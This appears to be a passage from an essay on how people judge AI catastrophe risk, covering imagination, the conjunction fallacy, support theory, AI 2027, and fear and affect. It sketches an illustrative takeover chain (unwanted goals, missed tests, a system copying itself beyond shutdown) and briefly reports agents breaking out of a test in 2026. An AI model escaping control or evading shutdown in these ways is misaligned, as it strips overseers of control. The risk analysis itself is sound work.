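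In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, a 2012 reprint of a 1985 experiment, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues studied what happens when an event is hard to imagine. Students read about a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. In both groups, some students only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the disease. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, and trying to imagine the hard ones made them think it less likely.

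Trying to imagine the inflamed liver seems to have lowered students' estimates, because students who only read the same description gave higher ones. An inflamed liver may sound rarer than a headache, but that would have affected both groups. Still, the experiment is old and involved an invented disease. Several studies provide evidence that imagining raises estimates, but the evidence that a failed attempt lowers them, which matters more for superintelligence, comes largely from this one.

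In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked people to list either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate how assertive they were. The people who listed twelve rated themselves as less assertive, even though they had recalled more evidence of assertiveness. Twelve examples are hard to think of, and the researchers concluded that people took this difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive. In a further experiment, the researchers played music while people tried to remember, so that they could blame the music for the difficulty. People who can blame the music should stop treating the difficulty as a clue about themselves. By the same reasoning, someone who learns that everybody finds superintelligence hard to picture should give less weight to her own difficulty.

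Researchers disagree about whether the memory effect is real. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect on average. It estimated that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, could account for up to a third of the effect. The feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of the effect, so something else must also have contributed. For instance, people who struggle to find twelve examples might start remembering times when they were not assertive.

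Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychology, argues that the typical effect is close to zero. It reports that the assertiveness experiment failed to replicate in a nationally representative sample of 1,323 people, and that this was the only failure among the twelve experiments the project repeated. A smaller preregistered replication, with its analysis planned in advance, also failed. The original experiments were much smaller, and the first had 36 participants.

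The blog also reanalysed Weingarten and Hutchinson's data. Seven of their data points came from samples of fewer than ten people, and six of those seven were subsets of the 198 children in a single unpublished dissertation. When the blog gave larger studies more weight and corrected for publication bias, the estimated effect fell to almost zero. Such corrections rely on assumptions that experts may reasonably dispute about studies that never reached a journal. But the failure in the large national sample doesn't depend on those assumptions, and it counts heavily against the effect, at least for assertiveness.

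People have known themselves for years, so a few minutes of remembering may barely change their view of their own character. Replication Index finds stronger results for questions on which people's opinions are less settled, such as how expensive a shop is or how much they would pay for a trip to England. Most people's opinions about superintelligence are even less settled, so the effect could be larger there, but this is a guess. It's plausible that people treat a harm as unlikely because they can't picture it, but the experiments don't establish how often this happens or how much it changes their estimates.

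### Bringing distant risks closer

Psychological distance is how far off an event feels in time, space, social relation or likelihood. People tend to imagine distant events abstractly and close ones in detail. Joan can describe what a late frost would do to her seedlings next week, but she pictures no particular day or place when she thinks of "human extinction by 2100." Because likelihood is itself a kind of distance, Joan may think extinction is unlikely because it feels remote, or it may feel remote because she has considered the arguments and thinks it unlikely.

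One way to test whether distance matters is to reduce it. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that helps people write stories about a risk striking their own lives. The program asks participants about their circumstances, writes an opening to match, and suggests short continuations as they write. The paper reports two preregistered experiments with the program, neither about AI risk. One, on cuts to science funding, had 1,007 American participants. Those who used the program wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of the cuts. In the other, with 894 participants, those who used it wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life.

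The researchers compared the program with two alternatives. Some participants read a ready-made story on the same topic. Others used the program to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers varied.

| Effect of writing with the As-If Machine | Science funding | Satellite attack |
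|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The program reliably made both risks feel closer, but its effect on policy support was much less consistent. The main outcome questions covered how close the event felt and what participants thought about policy, including spending and voting, but not how likely they thought the event was. Some of the closeness questions asked whether participants could clearly imagine the effects on their own lives, so the rise in closeness was partly a rise in how well they could picture the event. The experiments therefore show that a few minutes of writing can make a remote risk easier to imagine, but not whether it makes the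 risk seem more likely.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that policy support moved more for satellites than for science funding because fewer people had already made up their minds about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites over the previous two years. Superintelligence may have been closer to satellites in this respect a few years ago, but after the headlines and party quarrels of 2026, it may now be closer to science funding.

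The stories also put some people off. Of the participants who made substantive criticisms of the satellite exercise, 37% found it implausible, and one called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about extinction would presumably strike more people as implausible. But these complaints were more common in the satellite study, where the program changed policy views most, so they didn't stop it from working. Other participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy question.

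Some evidence from other risks suggests that imagining a harm can change how great people judge the risk to be, as well as how they feel about it. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research on COVID-19 in which people imagined a scenario from their own lives. In one of the studies, this raised the perceived risk of catching or passing on the virus, but only among older adults. The participants were living through a pandemic and could combine what they imagined with figures about actual infections, which nobody can do for superintelligence. Ashkinaze and colleagues also point out that attempts to reduce psychological distance have had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour. And a scenario that raises someone's estimate of a risk does not necessarily make the estimate more accurate, since adding detail can make a story seem more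 probable than it is.

### When difficulty is evidence

A sceptic can reply that some things are hard to imagine because they are impossible or because their description makes no sense. Nobody can picture a round square, and we rightly conclude that none exist. If superintelligent machines wiping out humanity is also hard to picture, perhaps the idea has a similar fault, and people who find it unlikely are responding to that fault.

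The sceptic is right that difficulty imagining an event can be evidence that it is impossible. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often impossible things are hard to imagine than possible ones. Suppose 90% of impossible things are hard to imagine, and 60% of possible things are too. Someone who thought an event had a 50% chance of being impossible, and then found it hard to imagine, should raise that estimate only to 60%. If the two percentages were equal, she shouldn't change her estimate at all.

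How easily we can picture something is an unreliable guide to whether it is possible. We can easily picture a wheel that turns forever and drives a mill, though physics rules it out. Curved space is nearly impossible to picture, but physicists have measured its effects.

Several of the obstacles to imagining these harms would exist whether or not the danger is real. A beginner can't predict a much better player's moves, whether or not that player exists. A technology that nobody has built has no record of disasters, whether it will turn out to be safe or deadly. Difficulty imagining the harms for these reasons is therefore very weak evidence against the risk.

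An imagined catastrophe can be ruled out if spelling it out reveals a contradiction or a conflict with a law of nature. Suppose a story about an AI takeover requires the machine to forecast the weather hour by hour a year ahead. Tiny errors in measuring the atmosphere would grow until the forecast was useless, and greater intelligence would not remove them. The story fails, and its author can't save it by saying that a superintelligence would find a way. But the failure of one story doesn't refute the others. The sceptic would have a stronger case if every plausible route to catastrophe needed the same doubtful step, such as a machine building its own factories without anyone noticing, because people who fear superintelligence would then have to defend that step.

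## What vivid stories and detailed scenarios do to judgment

Suppose a customer tells Joan, the garden-centre owner, that AI might wipe out humanity this century. She shrugs. The customer then says that a company in California will build a system cleverer than its own staff and rush it out because a Chinese rival is only weeks behind. The customer adds that the company will lose control of the system, which will design a virus that kills everyone. Joan finds this much more believable. But the story can't be more probable than the first claim, because if the story comes true, AI wipes out humanity, and AI might do that in other ways too.

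Joan has committed the conjunction fallacy, which is rating a detailed story as more probable than a less detailed claim that the story entails. A conjunction joins several claims with "and", and adding another claim can never raise its probability.

### The feminist bank teller

The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which can't be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

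The description of Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the answer fit her better. The students seem to have judged how well each answer fitted Linda instead of how probable it was. When the researchers dropped the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the answers correctly.

Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To remove any reason for reading it that way, the researchers had another 119 students rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. In another version, the plain statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and the error rate fell to 57%. Training in statistics helped more. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics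 courses, 36% made the mistake on the rating scale.

Knowing the subject did not prevent the error. When practising physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability, an average of 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

### Adding a cause

Stories about AI work mostly by supplying causes, rather than by fitting a stereotype as Linda's does. Tversky and Kahneman tested causes too. They told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age described a different, unrelated man, and so no longer helped to explain the heart attack, only 29% made the corresponding error.

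The experiments most similar to forecasts of AI catastrophe asked about events in the following year. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chance of a flood in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. That July, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, mostly professional analysts, estimated the chances of international events. Half of each group saw only the outcome, and the other half saw the outcome with a possible cause. The table gives the average estimates (geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very high answers).

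| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowning more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

The forecasters judged an invasion followed by a diplomatic break to be more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason. The effect was smaller for a big fall in oil consumption. The researchers suspect that such a fall already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning them adds little.

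Each person in these forecasting experiments saw only one version, so nobody contradicted herself. A forecaster who read about Poland may have realised that she had overlooked a way for relations to collapse, and sensibly raised her estimate. In that case, the people who saw the short version made the mistake, by failing to think of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman allow for this, saying that people overestimate events that fit a familiar picture, underestimate events that don't, or both.

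So if a story about superintelligence raises someone's estimate of the danger, it may have misled her or shown her something she had missed. The conjunction rule only requires her estimates to be coherent, so she can't use it to find out which. If Joan gives the customer's story 10%, but 10% seems far too high for "AI wipes out humanity this century", she should lower her estimate of the story.

Changing the form of the question can make this easier to see. In another version of the heart-attack problem, 65% of students made the error when they estimated percentages of the men in a survey, but 25% did when they estimated numbers out of 100 men. The rate fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Joan could imagine 100 possible futures and count those in which AI wipes out humanity, then those in which it happens just as the customer described. This wouldn't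 tell her what the first number should be, but she would probably notice if the second was larger.

### Picturing without explaining

A story gives its listener both an explanation and something to picture, and either might change the listener's judgment. Carroll (1978) tried to separate the two in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. In the experiment, 97 students imagined Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 election. Some also had to explain the victory, but their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it, so picturing the event seems to have been enough to change predictions.

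In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record of wins and losses. It isn't clear why imagining a season changed only one of these closely related forecasts. The result is some evidence against the idea that a vivid story about AI would shift all of a person's beliefs about AI.

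### Six likely steps

Long stories create a further problem even when every part is believable. Suppose each step below has an 80% chance of happening if all earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---|
| A company builds a system that outthinks its staff | 80% |
| The system has a goal that nobody wanted | 64% |
| The company's tests miss the problem | 51% |
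| The company lets the system run its computers | 41% |
| The system copies itself to places where nobody can switch it off | 33% |
| It wipes out humanity | 26% |

A listener who finds each step fairly likely may think the whole story is fairly likely, when its probability is about one in four. The storyteller can make it more convincing by explaining that the company skipped some tests because a rival was catching up. But this explanation can't make the story more probable, since the company might have skipped the tests out of laziness.

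Yudkowsky, who is himself very worried about superintelligence, warns against being swayed by added detail in two short essays. *Conjunction Fallacy* invites readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. *Burdensome Details* recommends asking where each one came from. If a forecast says that China will start an arms race, for example, a reader could ask how the forecaster knows it will be China.

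Reassuring stories have the same weakness. Suppose a government's plan for keeping AI under control has seven stages, and each has a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The whole plan has only about a 48% chance of working (0.9⁷). Its designers may still feel confident, because they can easily picture the one sequence in which every stage works, while failure could happen at any of the seven stages and is unlikely at each. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios favours an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways.

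### Listing the causes

The 26% is the chance of one story, and other stories also end in catastrophe. Listing them to add up their probabilities can itself change the estimate of the total risk.

Tversky and Derek Koehler explain why in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. When someone judges whether A or B is true,

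P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s(A) is the felt support for A, or roughly how strong the case for it seems. Suppose Joan's felt support for "AI catastrophe by 2100" is 1 and her support for "no AI catastrophe by 2100" is 19. She will put the chance of catastrophe at 1/20, or 5%.

Unpacking means listing the ways an event could happen, and it tends to raise s(A). The list reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and makes them think more about the ones they remembered. Suppose a pollster asks Joan about four kinds of AI catastrophe separately. She gives 4% to an engineered virus, 3% to machines that escape human control, 2% to an attack on power and water supplies, and 2% to a war that automated weapons start by accident. These add up to 11%, though she has learned no new facts about AI. In the formula, it is as if her support for catastrophe rose from 1 to about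 2.35 while her support for the alternative stayed at 19.

Adding the figures gives the exact chance of at least one disaster only if no two of them can happen together. If they were independent, that chance would be 10.6%, nearly the same as the sum. But the disasters may overlap, since a system that escaped human control might use a virus. If all four answers describe largely the same futures, the chance could be as low as 4%.

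Even without any overlap, Joan's 11% isn't necessarily better than her 5%. She may have forgotten about automated weapons the first time, in which case the list helped. But lists can also inflate estimates. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people took the last digit of their phone number and estimated what percentage of couples had that number of children. The estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%, which the true percentages can't do. Because the digit was random, nobody could have taken the question as a hint that the answer was high. Rounding may inflate the total further when the disasters are rare. If Joan believes that a cause has a 0.3% chance but writes down 1%, thirty such causes will add 30 percentage points to her total instead of 9.

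Whoever writes the list also chooses what to unpack. *Support Theory* reports that unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the original event. The pollster could have asked Joan to consider that progress might stall, that engineers might learn to control these systems, or that governments might ban them. If this doubled her support for "no AI catastrophe" from 19 to 38, her estimate would fall from 5% to about 2.6%.

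However, in six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that "unpacking" an event into a list of specific possibilities could often make it seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. They argue that the extra detail makes the description harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. A list of AI disasters might therefore raise the estimate of someone new to the subject but lower the estimate of someone who already knows the details. This explanation deserves some caution because it resembles the one for the ease-of-recall experiments, some of which have failed to replicate.

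### When there are too many steps

Multiplying the probabilities of each step in a persuasive story is a good way to correct for its appeal, but it can make an estimate much too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky thinks the method was at fault and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

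Some careful estimates of the danger from AI are made by multiplying several probabilities together. In a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities and got about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Such a calculation goes wrong if the steps are correlated and the forecaster ignores this. Suppose Joan thinks AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance if they are hard to control and a 10% chance if they are easy to control. Considered alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the right answer is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, which is about 27%. Once the first few steps have happened, Joan should be nearly sure that AI systems are hard to control, so she should give each later step about a 90% chance.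 The multiplication is valid only if she estimates each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, which takes effort when she doesn't believe they will.

Catastrophe may also be possible without every step in a story. In the six-step story, the company lets the system run its computers. A system might instead break into those computers without permission, much as OpenAI's agents got out of their test in the summer of 2026. The 80% for that step leaves out this possibility, so 26% would be too low as an estimate of catastrophe by any route.

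Another problem is that many cautious forecasters dislike giving a probability above 90%. If ten steps are each 99% certain, the whole sequence has a 90% chance. A forecaster who writes 90% for each step will end up with 35%, so anyone who wants a low number can get one by splitting the story into more steps.

People who expect disaster can use the same trick. They can say that humanity will survive only if researchers solve a hard technical problem, companies adopt the solution, governments enforce it, and so on, until survival looks hopeless. A forecaster can protect herself by estimating the chances of both catastrophe and survival and checking that they add up to 100%. If six steps to catastrophe give 2% and six steps to survival also give 2%, the total is only 4%, so she must have left out some routes or misjudged some steps.

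Despite these faults, splitting a question into parts often helps. In the heart-attack problem, 31% of students who first estimated what percentage of the men were over 55 made the conjunction error, compared with 65% of those who didn't. Splitting a question also shows people where they disagree. Two people whose risk estimates are 1% and 30% can find out whether they differ about how hard the systems are to control or about how much damage an uncontrolled one could do.

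### Films and novels

Many writers assume that fiction has shaped what people believe about dangerous AI. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues a strong version of this claim, saying that novelists such as Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov inspired several generations of scientists and engineers, and that science fiction can make an idea seem established whether or not it is sound. In his view, stories about AI can be useful as metaphors but not as forecasts, because they are drama written for a popular audience.

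Grba is right that a plot needs things a forecast doesn't. A film about a machine that kills everyone in an afternoon, before anyone notices, would have no struggle to show. So filmmakers give the machine a face, a motive and a weakness that the hero can discover. Someone who learned about AI from such films might worry about the wrong things, such as robots with guns, and be too optimistic about humanity's chances of fighting back. Fiction can therefore understate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

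But Grba argues for science fiction's influence without measuring it. A poll showing that fans of *Terminator* worry more about AI would not prove that influence, since people who already worry about machines may like films about them. Ideas also pass from computer science into fiction as well as the other way, as Grba acknowledges. Vernor Vinge, who helped to popularise the idea of runaway machine intelligence, was both a computer scientist and a novelist. Even if every belief about superintelligence came from a novel, that wouldn't make the beliefs false.

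Experiments with the As-If Machine, Ashkinaze and colleagues' story-writing program, compared using it with reading a story and with unrelated writing. Subtracting the program's advantage over reading from its advantage over unrelated writing gives a rough, indirect estimate of the effect of reading a story. By that estimate, reading made cuts to science funding feel closer by about 0.4 standard deviations and an attack on satellites by about 0.5, both sizeable effects. It barely changed support for related policies (by about −0.1 and 0.1). Neither story was about AI, but the results suggest that a story can make a danger feel much more immediate without changing readers' minds about what to do.

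### *AI 2027*

Some forecasters now deliberately write their forecasts as stories. In April 2025 a group that included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a detailed account of the next few years at a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company's AI systems take over more and more of its research, and each generation helps build the next. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race with China continues and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and humans stay in charge.

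Despite their warnings, Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. *AI 2027* can do both. Someone who can't picture how an AI company might lose control of its systems can read one account of it, and a critic can point to the step she thinks is impossible, which she couldn't do with a vague warning.

As a prediction, though, the full story of *AI 2027* is almost certainly false because it contains so many details. That doesn't count against the general worry, since people would still be in danger if a dangerous system arrived in 2031 and a different country built it. Readers can also easily overrate the story's success on early details. If AI systems get better at programming as fast as it predicts, that supports its account of AI progress, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the systems would turn on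 people. The two endings may also lead readers to feel that each has about a 50% chance, but having two endings doesn't imply that they are equally likely.

The popularity of *AI 2027* doesn't show whether it changed many people's estimates. The timing of the rise in worry that YouGov reported during 2025 is consistent with such an effect, but plenty of other AI news appeared in those months, and the national figure doesn't show what the worried people had read. A proper test would randomly assign people to read the scenario, a dry summary of the same argument or something unrelated, and would ask for their probabilities afterwards and again a month later. Without the dry summary, nobody could tell whether readers had responded to the story or to the reasons in it. Such a scenario might also owe its appeal partly to being what the philosophers Agar and Vilaça call a charismatic threat.

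### When an everyday setting lowers concern

It would be easy to conclude that making a danger more concrete always makes people more concerned. A survey of 139 students, most of them in computing or data science at one American university, found something different. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, asked the students how concerned they were about twelve named risks, such as loss of privacy and autonomous weapons. The students also rated the risk of ten realistic uses of AI, such as a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits. On a five-point scale, the named risks averaged 3.70 and the everyday scenarios 3.10. (Elsewhere the paper gives 2.98 for the scenarios, which matches the average of the ten separate ratings, so the true gap is probably a little larger.)

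Privacy scored 3.98 when students rated it as a named risk and 3.14 when they read about it in a smart-home scenario. The gap was wider for psychological harm, which scored 3.63 as a named risk and 2.38 in a scenario about an assistant that manages tasks and routines. The gap was small for autonomous weapons (3.81 and 3.45), perhaps because a drone that responds to threats by itself sounds dangerous even when the risk isn't named.

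These results count against the view that concreteness always raises concern, but they don't show that it lowers concern. The scenarios never named the risk, so students had to notice the privacy problem in the smart home before they could worry about it. The scenarios also described useful products, with nothing going wrong. The questions differed too, because students rated how concerned they were about the named risks but how much risk they saw in the scenarios. Someone can think a privacy breach would be awful but that this particular assistant is unlikely to cause one.

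One result suggests the opposite. Of the twelve named risks, the students were least concerned about the vaguest, "general AI risks", which received a rating of 2.99. Naming a specific harm may therefore raise concern, while describing a familiar, helpful product may lower it, even though both make the subject more concrete. To test this, Yu and colleagues would need to vary the two separately, for instance by describing the same smart home to everyone and telling only half of them that it records their conversations.

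## How fear changes estimates of risk

A story about a runaway machine can frighten people as well as help them picture one. Psychologists have studied how fear affects people's judgments mainly by looking at other dangers, such as terrorism and disease. A few surveys have measured fear of AI that surpasses human intelligence, but they cannot show whether that fear leads people to expect harm or results from expecting it.

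### From a threat to a gloomier forecast

According to appraisal theories, people's emotions depend on how they interpret their situation. Suppose Joan hears glass breaking at her garden centre one night. If she doesn't know who is out there or whether she could stop them, she will feel afraid. If she looks out and sees her neighbour's son throwing stones at the greenhouse, she will feel angry. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but an angry person usually feels sure of what has happened and able to do something about it, while a frightened person doesn't.

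The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that these interpretations carry over to later events. In their appraisal-tendency framework, a frightened Joan would also see a loan she is considering as uncertain and beyond her control, and so judge it riskier, while an angry Joan would judge it safer. They expected the effect to last until the problem that caused the emotion was gone. An older theory held that any bad mood makes people pessimistic, so fear and anger should both raise estimates of risk.

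Superintelligence seems likely to frighten people because nobody knows when it will arrive or what it will do, and most people can do little about it. But someone who blames a reckless company, and thinks the government could stop it, may feel angry instead. If the framework applies here, she would rate the danger lower than a frightened person who had read the same news.

Lerner and Keltner tested their idea in four studies, published as *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). In one, 601 people estimated their chances of various good and bad life events. Fearful people were more pessimistic, while angry people were more optimistic and gave estimates much like those of happy people. In another, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. Fearful people tended to avoid the gamble and angry people to take it. Most of the studies measured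 how fearful or angry people usually were, but in one the researchers induced the emotions and found the same pattern. People's sense of control partly explained this pattern.

Fearful and angry people's risk estimates differed much less when it was clear how certain and controllable an event was. Emotion seems to have more influence when people can't tell how much control anyone has over the outcome, as with superintelligence.

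Some of the original results narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with p values of 0.055 and 0.08. Lu, Efendić and Feldman, in *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, therefore repeated three of the four studies with 780 Americans, enough to detect a correlation as weak as 0.12. Their results supported the framework for people's overall optimism and for positive and ambiguous events, but not for negative events or for the choice between a guaranteed result and a gamble.

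The framework's failure for negative events matters because an AI catastrophe would be a negative event. But the framework makes predictions about anger and happiness as well as fear, so this failure doesn't show that fear has no effect on estimates of bad events. Lu and colleagues also left out the study that induced the emotions, so they did not test whether fear causes pessimism. The evidence on gambles is also mixed. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) describes an experiment in which researchers made some people angry and frightened others. The angry people took more risks in a gambling task than the frightened people did.

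### Fear and anger after September 11

The best evidence that fear changes estimates of a real danger comes from a national experiment after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. A member of the research team describes it in Schneier on Security's *Security Perception* (2008). The team's earlier laboratory subjects had no strong feelings about the risks they were judging. After the attacks, Americans had strong feelings and a great deal of information about terrorism, and the team wanted to know whether emotion would still affect their estimates. Pilot tests identified news clips that mainly caused fear, such as a report on bioterrorism, and others that mainly caused anger, such as one showing people celebrating the attacks.

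*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes a November 2001 survey of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. They estimated the probability of five terror-related events over the next 12 months, such as being injured in an attack, and of three routine risks, such as being the victim of a violent crime other than terrorism. People within 100 miles of the World Trade Center and people further away differed in their estimates of the terror risks, but not of the routine ones.

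*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner et al., 2003) reported that fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. This held both for emotions the researchers induced and for emotions people already felt.

A frightening report about bioterrorism might raise a viewer's estimate of the risk through the information it contains, not only through fear. But anger about the attacks also changed people's estimates of routine events such as catching the flu. A news clip about terrorism contains no information about the flu, so in this case emotion distorted judgment.

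Anger brought people closer to the truth only because both groups greatly overestimated the risk of further attacks, so the result doesn't show that the angry people were better judges. If people had been underestimating the danger, anger would have made their estimates worse and fear would have improved them. Nobody knows whether the public overestimates or underestimates the risk from superintelligence.

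Women gave higher estimates of risk than men, and women's greater fear and men's greater anger explained 60% to 80% of the gap. Frightened people also tended to favour conciliation, such as better relations with Muslim countries, while angry people tended to favour deporting foreigners without valid visas. If something similar happens with AI, a pollster who asks only whether people are "concerned" will group frightened and angry people together, although they may disagree about both the size of the danger and what to do about it.

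### Why liking a technology can make it seem safer

Fear is one of many feelings that can affect judgments of risk. People who follow the affect heuristic judge risks and benefits by whether a thing feels good or bad. If people do this, telling them about a technology's benefits should make them think it is safer, even when they learn nothing about its risks. Melissa Finucane and her colleagues tested this in 2000 with technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimates of the risks, and people who learned that the risks were low tended to raise their estimates of the benefits. In another experiment, making people answer quickly strengthened their tendency to see beneficial things as safe and risky things as of little use, presumably because people in a hurry rely more on their feelings.

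Benefits and safety don't generally go together, because societies put up with dangerous technologies mainly when they are useful, as cars are, and get rid of many that are useless.

Suppose Joan uses a chatbot to write to her suppliers, and it saves her five hours a week. According to the affect heuristic, her estimate of the risk from superintelligence will fall. But she learns almost nothing from the time saved about whether humans could control a far more capable system. Rapid improvement in the chatbot might even be a reason to expect such a system sooner. If the chatbot reliably follows her instructions, that is relevant evidence, but only about a much weaker system.

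In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 159 American adults about the "technological singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. People who felt more positive about it tended to expect more benefits (a correlation of 0.62) and less harm (−0.56). People who expected more benefits also tended to expect less harm (−0.38).

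The affect heuristic would produce these correlations, but so would careful reasoning. Someone who has studied the subject and concluded that the singularity would go well will expect more benefits and less harm, and will feel good about it. Finucane's experiments avoided this problem by controlling what people learned.

These expectations were much less closely linked to using AI than to liking the idea of the singularity. Heavier users of AI expected slightly more benefits from the singularity (0.18). They also expected less harm (−0.10) and felt less fear (−0.11), but neither link was statistically significant. In YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users of AI tools were more worried about extinction than people who never used them. Many people may use AI because their job requires it, or because they find it both impressive and alarming. So the affect heuristic gives a reason to expect lower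 estimates of risk from people who enjoy using AI, but not from everyone who uses it.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether people chose to be exposed to them. The ratings tended to fall along two dimensions. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood. Nuclear reactors scored high on both. People generally saw dreaded hazards as riskier and wanted them regulated more strictly.

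The table places superintelligence on some of the main features. These placements are a matter of argument, not ratings from a survey.

| Feature | Dimension | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Could kill very many people at once | Dread | High, since the worst case is human extinction |
| Hard to control | Dread | High, since losing control is one of the main fears |
| Involuntary | Dread | High, since people can't opt out of what a few companies build |
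| Threatens future generations | Dread | High, since extinction would prevent them from existing |
| New | Unfamiliarity | High, though films have made the idea familiar |
| Poorly understood by science | Unfamiliarity | High, since researchers disagree widely about the danger |
| Hard to observe | Unfamiliarity | Mixed, since a chatbot's answers are visible but unwanted goals may not be |
| Delayed harm | Unfamiliarity | Unclear, since disaster could come suddenly or after years of growing dependence |

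Superintelligence belongs among the most dreaded risks, but how unfamiliar people find it is less certain. Millions of people use chatbots every day. If they think of superintelligence as a better chatbot, it may feel familiar even though nobody has ever dealt with a superintelligent machine.

People can give a disaster a high score for dread and still think it unlikely. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread but consider relatively improbable. Someone might also dread a disaster caused by superintelligence while thinking it improbable.

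Castelo and Ward applied the idea of dread to everyday uses of AI. They asked 400 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how risky it was to rely on AI for medical tasks, for driving cars and in general. They focused on tasks where a mistake could have serious consequences, which they treated as similar to dread. But participants rated overall risk, not separate features such as novelty or involuntariness, and the researchers set aside AI with human-like abilities in every area. Their results therefore can't confirm where superintelligence belongs in the table.

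### When the odds drop out

Fear can also affect how people respond to a probability they already accept. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how bad an outcome is while ignoring how likely it is. He gives the example of people who refused to fly after September 11. Flying was hardly more dangerous for most of them than before, and those who instead drove long distances put themselves at greater risk of an accident.

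In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a painful electric shock or the loss of $20. Some people faced a 1% chance of the bad outcome and others a 99% chance. The table shows the typical answers.

| Bad outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

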